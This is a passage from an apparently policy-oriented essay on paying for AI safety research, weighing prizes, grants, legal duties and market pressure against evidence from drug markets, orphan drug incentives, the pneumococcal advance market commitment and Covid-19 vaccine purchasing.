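Tsoy's formulas can be applied to a rough example with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), where *s* equals 1 and the firms do some of the safety training themselves. Each firm's safety level, measured by the data behind it, is then 53 per cent above the level that would maximise industry profit. It is also about 3 per cent below the level that would be best for the firms and their customers together, even before counting any harm that accidents do to customers. So the firms invest "too much" only from their shareholders' point of view. More competition doesn't always improve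 safety, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect. In this example, each firm chooses a safety level about 17 per cent lower than it would if there were only two firms.

The provider suffers no losses from accidents itself, so it gains from safety only by charging higher fees. Suppose $10 million of extra safety work would be worth $15 million to the firms. If the provider can bargain for only half of that, it would get $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the work. This is a form of the hold-up problem, because the provider spends the money first and negotiates afterwards. The firms would be better off if they jointly promised to pay, but each bargains alone. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

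The provider's shortfall causes more accidents only if the firms rely entirely on the provider. If they do some training of their own, they make up the difference, though at a higher cost than the provider would have faced. When the firms do rely entirely on the provider, competition between them has the opposite effect to the shortfall. Each firm values the customers that a safer model would win from its rivals, so the firms may pay the provider for more safety than is best for the industry's combined profit. Because of these opposing effects, Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

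Tsoy also uses the model to compare the remedies. A strict enough minimum standard and higher fines for accidents both make companies invest more in safety, but they reduce profits. Very strict rules could lead firms to do without AI or could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they need funding. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, which makes the rules look more effective than they would be in practice.

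The model covers everyday errors, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. It is theoretical, and Tsoy doesn't test it against what companies actually spend. It also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful, which leaves out part of the safety tax (the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer).

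Even so, the model points to a risk for prize sponsors. A travel agency already wants a chatbot that gives correct answers, so a prize for fewer wrong answers might mostly reward work that customers would have paid for anyway. The agency has little reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the underlying AI model to design a weapon. Customers are least likely to pay for safety when the harm falls on other people, and in those cases the choice is between grants, prizes and legal duties.

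### Where the views part

Supporters of prizes, grants, legal duties and market pressure disagree mainly about five questions.

1. Does promised money move research? Delaney and the other advocates expect new teams and investors to come forward. People who prefer grants reply that researchers can't pay salaries with a promise, and people who trust the market suspect that much of the work would happen anyway.

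2. Does it work for distant targets? A better tool for auditors may need only a customer, but a solution to alignment needs discoveries that nobody can schedule. A team working on the second has to persuade investors to wait, perhaps for many years, for a prize that it may never win.

3. Can anyone specify a safety result well enough to pay for it? Unreliable tests are as much of a problem for an audit standard as for a prize. Grantmakers can avoid writing a specification, but they have to judge the researchers instead.

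4. Would frontier developers respond? A sum that can build a new non-profit may be too small to change a frontier developer's plans. That applies to a prize for research and also to a prize for mutual inspections between companies. Supporters of legal duties think that only an obligation will move the largest developers.

5. Could payment do harm? A badly chosen target could draw researchers away from better work, and models of AI races with rewards and penalties raise the further question of how payments affect the speed of development. A developer might also treat a safeguard that somebody else paid for as a reason to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

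## Do larger markets change what drug companies research?

Medicine is the easiest field in which to test whether promised money changes research. Public records show which drugs companies test and which ones regulators approve, and the market for a drug sometimes grows for reasons unrelated to science. Those cases help isolate the effect of money. A good drug also creates its own market, so simply comparing large and small markets would overstate that effect.

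Economists usually measure the effect of market size as an elasticity of innovation, the percentage change in new products or research that follows a 1 per cent change in market size. If a market grows by 10 per cent and companies then bring out 5 per cent more drugs, the elasticity is 0.5.

### When the population ages

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of America's baby boomers to test whether larger markets attract more new drugs. They assumed that the pattern of spending by age stayed the same in each of 33 categories of drugs, and calculated how changes in population and income would have altered each market between 1970 and 2000. Markets shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take, and the introduction of new drugs shifted in the same direction. For each 1 per cent of growth in a category's potential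 market, approvals of non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent, and approvals of drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by 4 to 6 per cent.

These elasticities look very large because they are measured against the potential market, which counts only people and their incomes. Drug use grew about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the potential market, so the response to the actual market is close to one for one. This conversion is rough, since people may have used more drugs partly because better ones had arrived.

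The result also depends on one drug category, antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7, and neither that estimate nor the one for new active ingredients is statistically significant.

Acemoglu and Linn compare drug categories with each other, so they learn more about where research goes than about how much of it there is. When they dropped their control for trends that affected every category, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to about 0.2. Many other things changed over those 30 years, so the lower number is not a reliable measure of total research either. Researchers who moved to drugs for the middle-aged may have stopped working on drugs for other patients. A safety funder would much rather draw engineers away from making models more powerful than away from other safety work.

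### When a government brings in customers

A policy change can enlarge a market almost at once, much faster than an ageing population does. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three such changes in the United States. A 1986 scheme protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. All three policies aimed to get existing vaccines to more people, not to encourage research.

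Companies did more research anyway. Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with up to 26 unaffected ones. The affected diseases gained an average of 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials each per year, on top of a mid-1980s average of only 0.5. The increase lasted until the data ended in 1999, which suggests that companies were not just bringing forward trials they had already planned. Approvals of new vaccines also rose after about seven years. However, the sample is small, and trials for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella barely changed.

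Finkelstein also calculated that companies spent about 6 cents on extra trials for each extra dollar of expected sales. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected sales by $518 million and $98 million a year, or $308 million on average. Each new trial represented about $16 million of spending, so an extra 1.2 trials a year cost roughly $19 million. The ratio is low partly because a new vaccine has to share the market with old ones. A prize that only new products could win would not be shared with old ones.

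Medicare Part D was a much larger change. Congress passed it in 2003 to subsidise prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans, and coverage began in 2006. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2008) compares drugs that Medicare patients use heavily with drugs they seldom use. The final version, from 2013, follows 49 drug classes from 1998 to 2010. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature, reports the study's main results. In 2004 and 2005, 26 per cent more drugs entered the first phase of human trials than expected from earlier trends, and by 2008 to 2010 the excess had reached 51 per cent. The elasticity is between 2.4 and 4.7 for first-phase trials and 2.8 for drug launches.

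Evidence from cancer research supports the link with Part D. Medicare already covered many cancer drugs, so the new programme should have affected cancer research less, and it did. But some of the growth may have come from companies shifting research away from drugs for other patients. Final-stage trials fell below their earlier trend in drug classes where Medicare patients filled at most a fifth of prescriptions, and drug companies' total research spending hardly grew between 2003 and 2005. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* (2026), which is mainly about an earlier US law, offers some evidence of an overall increase. Pharmaceutical innovation rose relative to innovation in other industries between 2004 and 2007, though the financial crisis makes later changes hard to interpret.

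### How much revenue goes with one more drug

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, find an average elasticity of 0.23, at the bottom of the range. They used drug sales from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and isolated the market growth that came from changes in population, national income and deaths from each disease. They measured innovation by counting the drugs with new active ingredients that companies brought to market.

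Dividing the average drug's revenue by the elasticity gives the extra revenue associated with one more drug. For example, if a disease area has 100 new drugs that each earn $575 million over their lifetimes, their total revenue is $57.5 billion. At an elasticity of 0.23, a 1 per cent increase in that revenue, or $575 million, is associated with 0.23 per cent more drugs, or 0.23 of a drug. One more drug is therefore associated with $575 million ÷ 0.23, or $2.5 billion, in extra revenue.

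Dubois and colleagues also report an average of $2.5 billion, which equals sales of $203 million a year for 20 years, discounted at about 5 per cent a year. They compared this with what drugs cost. Estimates at the time put the cost of developing one drug, including failures, at $800 million to $1 billion, and making and selling drugs took about half of revenue. A company would need sales of $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, so $2.5 billion is plausible.

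Acemoglu and Linn's own rough calculation gives a lower figure, about $1.5 billion over 15 years, but it equates growth in the potential market with growth in sales. If sales grow four times as fast as the potential market, the same calculation gives nearly $6 billion.

Dubois and colleagues had only 11 years of sales data, so they had to estimate sales for between 9 and 19 of the 20 years in each drug's life. Filson and colleagues warn that errors in those sales figures could have pushed their elasticity estimate towards zero.

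Much of the gap between the estimates of 0.23 and 6 comes from measuring different things. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate falls to between 1 and 1.5 when it is based on actual instead of potential markets. Dubois and colleagues count worldwide revenue, and companies earn higher margins in the United States. If sales elsewhere had no influence on research, the elasticity for American revenue would be 0.58.

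The response is probably strongest in the first years after a sudden change, which is the period Blume-Kohout and Sood measured. Companies rush in at first, but later ones see a crowded market and stay out. In Filson's 2012 simulation, abolishing price controls in every country almost tripled the number of research programmes at first, but the number then settled about 50 per cent above its starting level.

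After weighing these differences, Filson and colleagues put the typical long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue between 0.25 and 1.5, so a 10 per cent cut in revenue would reduce innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent. Every study they reviewed finds that more money goes with more research, but a sixfold range is too wide to be much help in setting the size of a payment.

Elasticities are also unreliable when a market starts near zero. Infant vaccination against hepatitis B rose from almost nothing to 90 per cent over a decade, so large a percentage increase that the elasticity is about zero even though the number of trials more than doubled. Flu trials rose from none to three a year, which makes their elasticity infinite. The usual remedy, measuring each change against the midpoint between start and finish, gives 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu. A funder creating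 a market for a safety product that nobody yet buys would do better to ask what a team would spend and how likely it is to succeed than to rely on an elasticity.

### Early research and quick pay-offs

Clinical trials come late in a drug's development, and the evidence that larger markets increase earlier-stage research is much weaker. Finkelstein did not detect an increase in animal testing or in vaccine patents. The estimates were positive but imprecise, and the data on animal tests were poor, so a modest effect may have gone undetected. Blume-Kohout and Sood excluded animal testing because their database was probably missing some of it.

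*Market Size and Research* looks at scientific publications instead and finds no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research in the decade after Part D began. This is consistent with the rise in trials, because a larger market gives a company a reason to test a promising compound it already has, but a university scientist earns nothing extra when Medicare buys more drugs.

For technologically distant targets, then, the evidence is stronger for grants than for a promise of customers. But none of these policies offered a reward for a scientific discovery, so they don't show what a large prize for one would do.

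Even among clinical trials, companies favour those that finish soon. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found this pattern in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* A trial in people with advanced cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug prolongs life, while a prevention trial may take many years. Companies may also do less prevention research because the science is harder, so Budish and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence.

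Companies may do less research on drugs that take longer to test, for two possible reasons. Companies may be too impatient, and patents last for a fixed term, normally 20 years from filing. If a company files when testing begins, a drug that takes 6 years to test has 14 years of protected sales left, while one that takes 16 years has 4.

A prize with no deadline would solve the patent problem, because it doesn't lose value while a team works. A prize that expires after five years would make the problem worse, and impatient investors would dislike a long project either way. The remedies that Budish and colleagues analyse include subsidies for long projects and trials that accept an earlier sign of success than survival. Milestone payments are similar to such trials and carry the same danger that the early sign may be a poor predictor of eventual success.

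### New treatments and new labels

An imitation adds as much to a count of new drugs as a breakthrough does. The first statin, lovastatin, lowered cholesterol by a new mechanism. Ten later statins used essentially the same mechanism, but each had a new active ingredient.

Something similar happened with vaccines. Only a third to two-fifths of the extra trials tested a vaccine against a single disease. The rest tested combinations of vaccines, which are usually a smaller technical advance, though they can be useful to patients. For most of the diseases, Finkelstein concludes that the extra research was a waste, because companies were only taking customers from each other. In one case, however, the new research brought larger benefits than giving more people the old vaccine.

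The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 illustrates how companies respond to a written definition. It offered them a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. At first a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, and few responded. In 1984 Congress replaced this test with a limit of 200,000 American patients per disease. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that did not qualify, and found that the Act raised the number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 per cent.

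For the rarest diseases, the increase was brief, probably because companies were testing drugs they had already shelved. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) points out that a tax credit cuts costs but does not increase sales, so it has less effect where there are few patients. Because a company gets the credit whether or not its drug works, the Orphan Drug Act is mostly an example of push funding, although it also gives successful companies seven years of exclusive sales.

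Companies also claimed the credit for diseases that were too common to qualify, by seeking approval for a subgroup of patients. If a drug could help 250,000 people, for example, a company could seek approval for a subgroup of 150,000, and doctors could still prescribe the drug to everyone else. Yin found unusually many trials for subgroups of diseases that were slightly too common to qualify. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the size of the approved group would suggest.

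Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were of this kind. Companies would have run at least a tenth anyway under another label. Splitting a disease can also be medically justified, so Yin had to infer the companies' motives from the pattern of trials.

Orphan drugs made up 5 per cent of new drugs in the late 1980s and 43 per cent in 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The tax credit can't account for all of that increase, since orphan drugs can also get faster approval based on smaller, shorter trials.

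### When prices fall

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate lower prices for some of the drugs it spends the most on, which has given economists a chance to study the effect of smaller markets. The first negotiated prices took effect in 2026.

The forecasts differ widely. The Congressional Budget Office expected 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years. *Models attempting to quantify the relationship between drug development and financial return* (2025) cites an estimate of 139 fewer over 10 years.

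In *Understanding biopharmaceutical investment decision-making*, Hofer, Radu and colleagues (2025) think the Budget Office's model probably understates the loss because it assumes that companies pursue any project with a positive expected profit after discounting. In 19 interviews with investors and drug companies, they heard that financial backers generally want at least three times their money back. If backers of a safety start-up wanted the same, a prize that only covered the start-up's expected costs would not be enough to attract them.

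The interviewees make money from drugs, so they have a reason to stress the harm of lower prices. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* (2025) reports that Rena Conti, a professor who testified to the Senate in September 2024, had found little evidence of a meaningful fall in venture capital for new drugs. Neither finding is conclusive, because a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval.

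The first effects may appear in research on drugs already on sale. Medicare can select a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, seven years after approval, but must wait eleven years to select a biologic, a drug made from living cells. *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027*, published in July 2026, cites early evidence that companies may be starting fewer studies of new uses for approved cancer drugs. It adds that the law may discourage such research most for small molecules.

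Large price cuts probably reduce research proportionally more than small ones. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation by Abbott and Vernon in which the elasticity is about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 per cent and 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 per cent. A cut that lowers the price to the cost of production eliminates profit and stops research. An equally large price increase would not raise profits by as large a percentage. Evidence from price cuts may therefore overstate what a new reward would achieve.

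### Rewards for neglected drugs

Priority review vouchers are closer to a prize, because a company gets nothing until it has an approved drug. Congress created them in 2007 for neglected tropical diseases and added rare childhood diseases in 2012. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher for faster review of another drug, and it can sell the voucher. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015.

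Vouchers have had disappointing results. Novartis won the first one in 2009 for a malaria drug that other countries had used for years. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found few studies, which showed little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had played a part in their decisions, but only one called them pivotal.

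The childhood programme began to lapse in December 2024, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it until September 2029. A company choosing a ten-year project in 2025 could not have known whether a voucher would be available at the end.

Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow bacterial resistance, so a valuable drug may sell very little. In 2012 Congress offered the makers of new antibiotics extra years of exclusive sales, but those are worth little if hardly anyone buys the drug.

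In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a subscription of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much hospitals used. Both drugs already existed, so the contracts could not have caused their invention. Each fee is also far below the $203 million a year that Dubois and colleagues associate with one additional new drug, so other countries would have to contribute to reach that amount. American legislators have proposed much larger subscriptions in the PASTEUR Act since 2020, but it had not become law by early 2026.

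### What AI would need to share with medicine

After 1991, hepatitis B vaccine makers knew that American doctors would vaccinate millions of infants every year. The maker of an AI safety tool would need similarly reliable customers for about as long as the tool takes to develop and pay for itself. A law requiring audits might provide them, as might a purchase commitment from a funder that has set the money aside. Without either, the company can only hope for sales, and the drug studies don't cover how companies respond to that.

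Patents would also have to stop rivals from selling copies. A drug patent covers a particular molecule, so rivals can read about it but can't sell it. The maker of a device for checking AI chips could patent it in much the same way. If anyone can copy an interpretability method from a paper, a cash prize would have to provide the reward that a patent provides for a drug.

No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the regulator accepts that it is safe and that it works, so companies gain from a larger market only if their drugs pass this test. Even so, companies exploited the definition of a rare disease, which was much simpler to check than whether a drug is safe and works. AI safety tools face no comparable test before they go on sale. A funder could subsidize purchases or offer cash in place of a patent, but it would still need someone to establish that the tool works before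 it paid.

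## What the pneumococcal and Covid-19 vaccine commitments achieved

Most of the markets in the drug studies grew for reasons unrelated to research. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation set out to create a market by pledging $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

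The first AMC had a technologically close target. American children had been getting a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and missed some of the strains common there. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Wyeth had better versions in late-stage trials. Early interest in AMCs had centred on malaria, which had no vaccine. Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, explain that the planners switched to pneumococcus because it was so deadly and because they could hope for quick results.

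### Dividing up $1.5 billion

Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 and opened it to 73 countries. Kremer and colleagues describe the terms:

1. A company promised to supply up to *X* million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
2. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so the company became entitled to *X*/200 of the $1.5 billion.
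3. The company collected its share as a top-up on the first doses it sold.
4. Once its share ran out, the company had to keep supplying at $3.50 or less until the ten years were over.

In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, each promised 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15 per cent of the annual target, so each company could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund added $3.50 a dose, doubling the price to $7, until the $225 million ran out after 64 million doses, a little over two years of full supply. Each company would sell its other 236 million doses at $3.50. If Gavi ordered every dose, each company would receive $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

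The companies had to supply as many doses as Gavi asked for, up to the limit they had promised. In return UNICEF, which buys on Gavi's behalf, guaranteed to buy only 20 per cent of the first year's doses, 15 per cent of the second year's and 10 per cent of the third year's. After that the companies carried the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

The $1.5 billion was also only a small part of the cost. Gavi and the recipient countries had to pay the base price of $3.50 a dose, of which the poorest countries contributed 20 cents. Snyder and colleagues calculate that Gavi's bill would reach $6.3 billion if the companies supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years. The donors had not set that money aside, which gave the companies another reason for doubt.

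### Why the payment depended on capacity

The *X*/200 rule was not in the original design. The economists who advised the scheme proposed it because a plain top-up on every dose lets a sole supplier build only a small factory.

At $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion fund would top up 429 million doses. A factory that makes 200 million doses a year would use up the money in about two years, and one that makes 50 million would take eight and a half. The company gets the full amount either way, and the smaller factory is cheaper to build. The company also loses nothing by waiting, provided that the unspent money earns interest that stays in the fund.

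In their theoretical paper on AMC design, Kremer and colleagues write the company's profit under the original design as

profit = π(*Q*) + β*F*

Here *Q* is the capacity that the company builds, π(*Q*) is the profit it would make without an AMC, *F* is the size of the fund, and β is the share of the gains that the company can win when it bargains with the donor. The term β*F* is the same whatever the value of *Q*, so the company builds the factory it would have built anyway. With the *X*/200 rule, and with *Q* in millions of doses a year, the profit becomes

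profit = π(*Q*) + β*F* × *Q*/200

for any capacity up to 200 million. Now a bigger factory earns more. Each extra million doses of promised annual supply entitles the company to another $7.5 million from the fund. GSK's new plant in Singapore cost $411 million and could make 300 million doses a year, which is about $1.4 million for each million doses. Snyder and colleagues assume a full cost of $4 million, because a company with spare capacity may also find it harder to hold out for high prices in richer countries.

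In their simulation, a sole supplier facing the rule would provide all 200 million doses a year. Without it, the supplier would provide 55 million, and the scheme's net benefit would fall from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Competition might partly replace the rule. Two companies without the rule would supply 187 million doses in the simulation, because each would rush to claim the money before the other. In Kremer and colleagues' bargaining model, however, a plain top-up adds nothing to capacity, no matter how many companies there are. The designers could not count on much competition anyway, because only two suitable vaccines were close to approval.

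The rule doesn't protect a company against weak demand. When Snyder and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that countries would want no doses, the simulated supplier promised none. Adding UNICEF's modest purchase guarantees brought the promise back to 200 million. The real companies were more cautious than the simulated one, and offered a total of 60 million doses in the first tender. Snyder and colleagues could not determine whether the companies or Gavi had kept that number low.

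A funder that paid a bonus on each AI verification device from a fixed pot would have the same problem with a sole manufacturer. The manufacturer would earn the bonuses even if it sold the devices slowly, so they would give it little reason to build a bigger production line.

### Faster vaccination

Supply to the 73 countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the consultancy Dalberg's final evaluation of the scheme. By the end of 2020, 60 of the countries had introduced the vaccine. The three companies that eventually took part had earned rights to $1.31 billion of the fund, which corresponds to 175 million doses a year under the *X*/200 rule.

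Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives. It is much harder to say how many of those lives the AMC saved, because Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine. They therefore compare it with rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a diarrhoeal disease and which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divide the share of children vaccinated in Gavi's countries by the share vaccinated worldwide. Gavi's countries caught up with the world almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have had pneumococcal vaccine, and 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

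However, rotavirus vaccine is an imperfect comparison. Snyder and colleagues mention early doubts about its safety in developing countries and a shift in funding priorities, and Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Dalberg also compared pneumococcal vaccine with vaccines against Hib, a cause of meningitis, and HPV, a cause of cervical cancer. Countries introduced pneumococcal vaccine faster than any of the other three. None is a close match, but it seems unlikely that all three were slow for unrelated reasons.

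The interviews make the AMC's part in this less clear. Dalberg spoke to 71 experts and found that few decision-makers in the recipient countries knew much about the AMC. They had introduced the vaccine because pneumococcus killed so many children, because Gavi encouraged them and because doses were available. The AMC probably helped most with availability.

Even a small effect could justify the money. GSK and Pfizer earned rights to $1.24 billion in top-ups. If the AMC caused only a tenth of the difference from rotavirus vaccine, the top-ups bought 1.2 million years of healthy life for about $1,000 each, not counting the ordinary price of the extra doses. The World Health Organization's standard counted anything under $1,638 per healthy year in these countries as highly cost-effective. This argument is harder for a safety funder to make, because nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm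 that an interpretability tool would prevent.

The AMC may also have encouraged manufacturers to expand capacity. GSK told the evaluators that it had invested $400 million in capacity and that the AMC had given it the confidence to do so. Pfizer reported spending more than $100 million. Both companies had planned at least part of this before the AMC launched, but it could still have influenced their plans because donors had announced the money two years earlier. GSK's plant also served other markets, so the AMC can't explain all of GSK's investment.

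Extra capacity came too late to prevent shortages. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. Gavi reports that a 2015 evaluation concluded the shortages ended sooner than they would have without the AMC. GSK and Pfizer later complained about having to store excess stock, because countries often introduced the vaccine later than Gavi had forecast. Both companies came to rely on their own forecasts instead. An AMC works by making companies confident of future sales, so a buyer that keeps overestimating demand makes its next AMC less effective.

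### Little sign of faster research

The AMC's first official objective was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines, but Dalberg found no evidence that it did. All five manufacturers interviewed said the AMC had not noticeably accelerated their research on new pneumococcal vaccines.

One new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, did reach Gavi's countries. It arrived in 2020, five years later than planned, after clinical trials that took eight or nine years. The Serum Institute had also received a development grant from the Gates Foundation in return for supplying poor countries at an agreed price, so even in this case nobody can separate the effect of the AMC from that of push funding.

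This is weak evidence against using AMCs for research, because the scheme offered companies very little for doing research. The Serum Institute's share of the fund was $75 million. A company with an even chance of success would risk no more than $37.5 million on research to win that, and Snyder and colleagues note that a new vaccine can require hundreds of millions of dollars for research and factories. Sales at the basic price added to the reward. But Gavi's 73 countries made up only about a tenth of the world market by value, so companies had much better reasons than the AMC to develop a pneumococcal vaccine.

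The AMC did encourage one kind of innovation, better packaging for a vaccine that already worked. GSK and Pfizer each developed a four-dose vial, which is cheaper per dose and takes up less refrigerated space than four single vials. They had to add a preservative, retest the vaccine's stability and go back to the regulators. One of the two companies told the evaluators that it would probably not have invested in the new vial without the AMC. That is only the company's word, but it is more specific than anything the companies said about research or factories.

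### Did the donors pay too much?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the main result was a windfall for two large companies. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) points out that 82 per cent of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GSK, for vaccines they had developed before the scheme began. The companies did not disclose their costs, so Gavi could not tell whether $3.50 was a fair basic price, let alone $7. Over the next decade they cut the basic price by only about 15 per cent. Countries that become too rich for Gavi's help have to pay for the vaccine themselves, and MSF doubts that all of them can afford it.

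MSF also complains that the AMC did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries acquire the technology. The Serum Institute's executive director had predicted that the large companies would take nearly all the money, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us". The institute then entered the market at $2 a dose.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors had to offer enough to persuade a company to take part, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. A company has to pay for its factory, and it may fear that if it charges poor countries a low price, richer ones will ask for the same. Offering too much wastes some money, but children die if the donors offer too little and the companies refuse. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 per cent risk that the companies would stay out.

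That result depends on what else the donors could have bought, since cheaper ways to save lives elsewhere would have given them more reason to bargain harder. If they could have used the savings to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the cut to $2 would have been a mistake at any risk of refusal above 1.5 per cent. If they could have bought one for $150, the cut would have been worth making unless the risk was above 25 per cent.

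The companies also stayed in the scheme as their prices fell, Pfizer's to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have taken part for less than $3.50. MSF is therefore probably right that the donors overpaid, though nobody could have known by how much in 2009, as the economists say. The expert group had interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but could not narrow down the cost of a dose.

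The subsidy's design may have kept prices up, because a company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised, whatever price it charged. A company that cut its price to $2 received a top-up of $5 a dose instead of $3.50, so it collected its share sooner, but the total stayed the same. Dalberg thinks this design, together with the Serum Institute's late arrival, probably explains why the AMC did little to stimulate price competition.

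### Orders and grants in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested advance purchasing of vaccines on a far larger scale. In May 2020 the United States government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and distribute a vaccine as fast as possible. The government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. It also had an option to buy more.

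Kremer and colleagues compare this to a "forcing contract", which pays a company only if it delivers a stated quantity. In their model, such a contract can lead even a sole supplier to build as much capacity as the donor would choose if it ran the company itself. The *X*/200 rule is weaker, because a company can still promise less and accept a smaller share.

Warp Speed also had to get factories built unusually early. Kremer explains in Chicago Policy Review's *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World* that a new vaccine normally takes at least three or four years to get from first tests to large-scale use, and that companies install most of their capacity only after the trials. In a pandemic, that delay leads to more deaths, so the factory has to be ready before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

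A company paid only for success would have to risk the whole cost of its factory, and a small one might not be able to raise the money. The US government ordered vaccines worth $29.2 billion and also paid for research, trials and manufacturing before the results were in. Moderna received federal money for its trials as well as an advance order. Pfizer relied on its order and its own money, though its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. American regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020.

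The grants may have made a difference even though Pfizer was just as quick without them. Both vaccines drew on decades of publicly funded research, including work on the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient into cells, and Pfizer could expect almost every government to want its vaccine, even without a contract. An AI company asked to develop an inspection tool would have neither advantage. Warp Speed is good evidence that a rich buyer can get a product quickly by using push and pull funding together, but it can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

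The international scheme, COVAX, tried to secure doses for countries that could not place such orders. Gavi proposed to raise $2 billion for it and to guarantee companies a volume of sales before regulators had licensed their vaccines. Itad's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative* describes how COVAX pooled many countries' money, and how one part of it, the COVAX AMC, used aid, private finance and philanthropy to buy doses for low- and middle-income countries.

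Despite its name, the COVAX AMC made separate deals with individual manufacturers, whereas the pneumococcal scheme made one offer to the whole market. The World Health Organization also allocated the vaccines, so countries did not choose between products. That made demand more certain for manufacturers, but it made the scheme a weaker test of whether countries wanted the vaccines donors had bought.

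In June 2021 COVAX expected to have two billion doses by January 2022, even after severe delays, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). But it delivered only its billionth dose that January. When factories are already at capacity, a new order mainly affects who gets the doses, and richer countries had ordered first. Gavi also had to find $775 million to help countries deliver the vaccines they received, because purchase contracts don't cover refrigerators or nurses.

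### Making more of a product and inventing a new one

The vaccine record supports advance commitments mainly for products that are already close to ready. Pneumococcal vaccine was nearly ready, and the commitment probably brought more doses, sooner, in a better vial. Covid-19 vaccines were new, but companies developed them with heavy push funding and amid extraordinary demand. Neither case shows that a promise to buy can by itself produce something that still needs basic research.

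In theory it can, and the contract may even be simpler. Kremer and colleagues show that the plain top-up, which does nothing to enlarge a sole supplier's factory, can still persuade the company to develop a product in the first place. The company goes ahead if

π + β*F* ≥ *R*

where *R* is the cost of research and π is the profit it expects from ordinary sales before paying for that research. If research costs $600 million, ordinary sales would bring in $200 million and the company can keep half of the fund after bargaining, the fund has to be $800 million. This assumes that the research is certain to succeed. If the chance is one in ten, the same reasoning gives a fund of $11.6 billion. Most distant targets are more like the second case, which is one reason why a fund that looks generous for a finished product may attract nobody to an unsolved problem.

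A distant target is also harder to describe, so a company may meet the wording of the contract with a useless product. The donor could refuse to pay, but if the money is locked in a fund that can't be spent on anything else, the donor gains more by agreeing to split it with the company. Kremer and colleagues therefore leave the decision to the recipient country, whose small payment acts as a "kill switch" for useless products. This arrangement also helps if the need disappears, for example if somebody wipes out malarial mosquitoes before a malaria vaccine is ready. Whether an AI contract could include a similar test depends on who the customers are.

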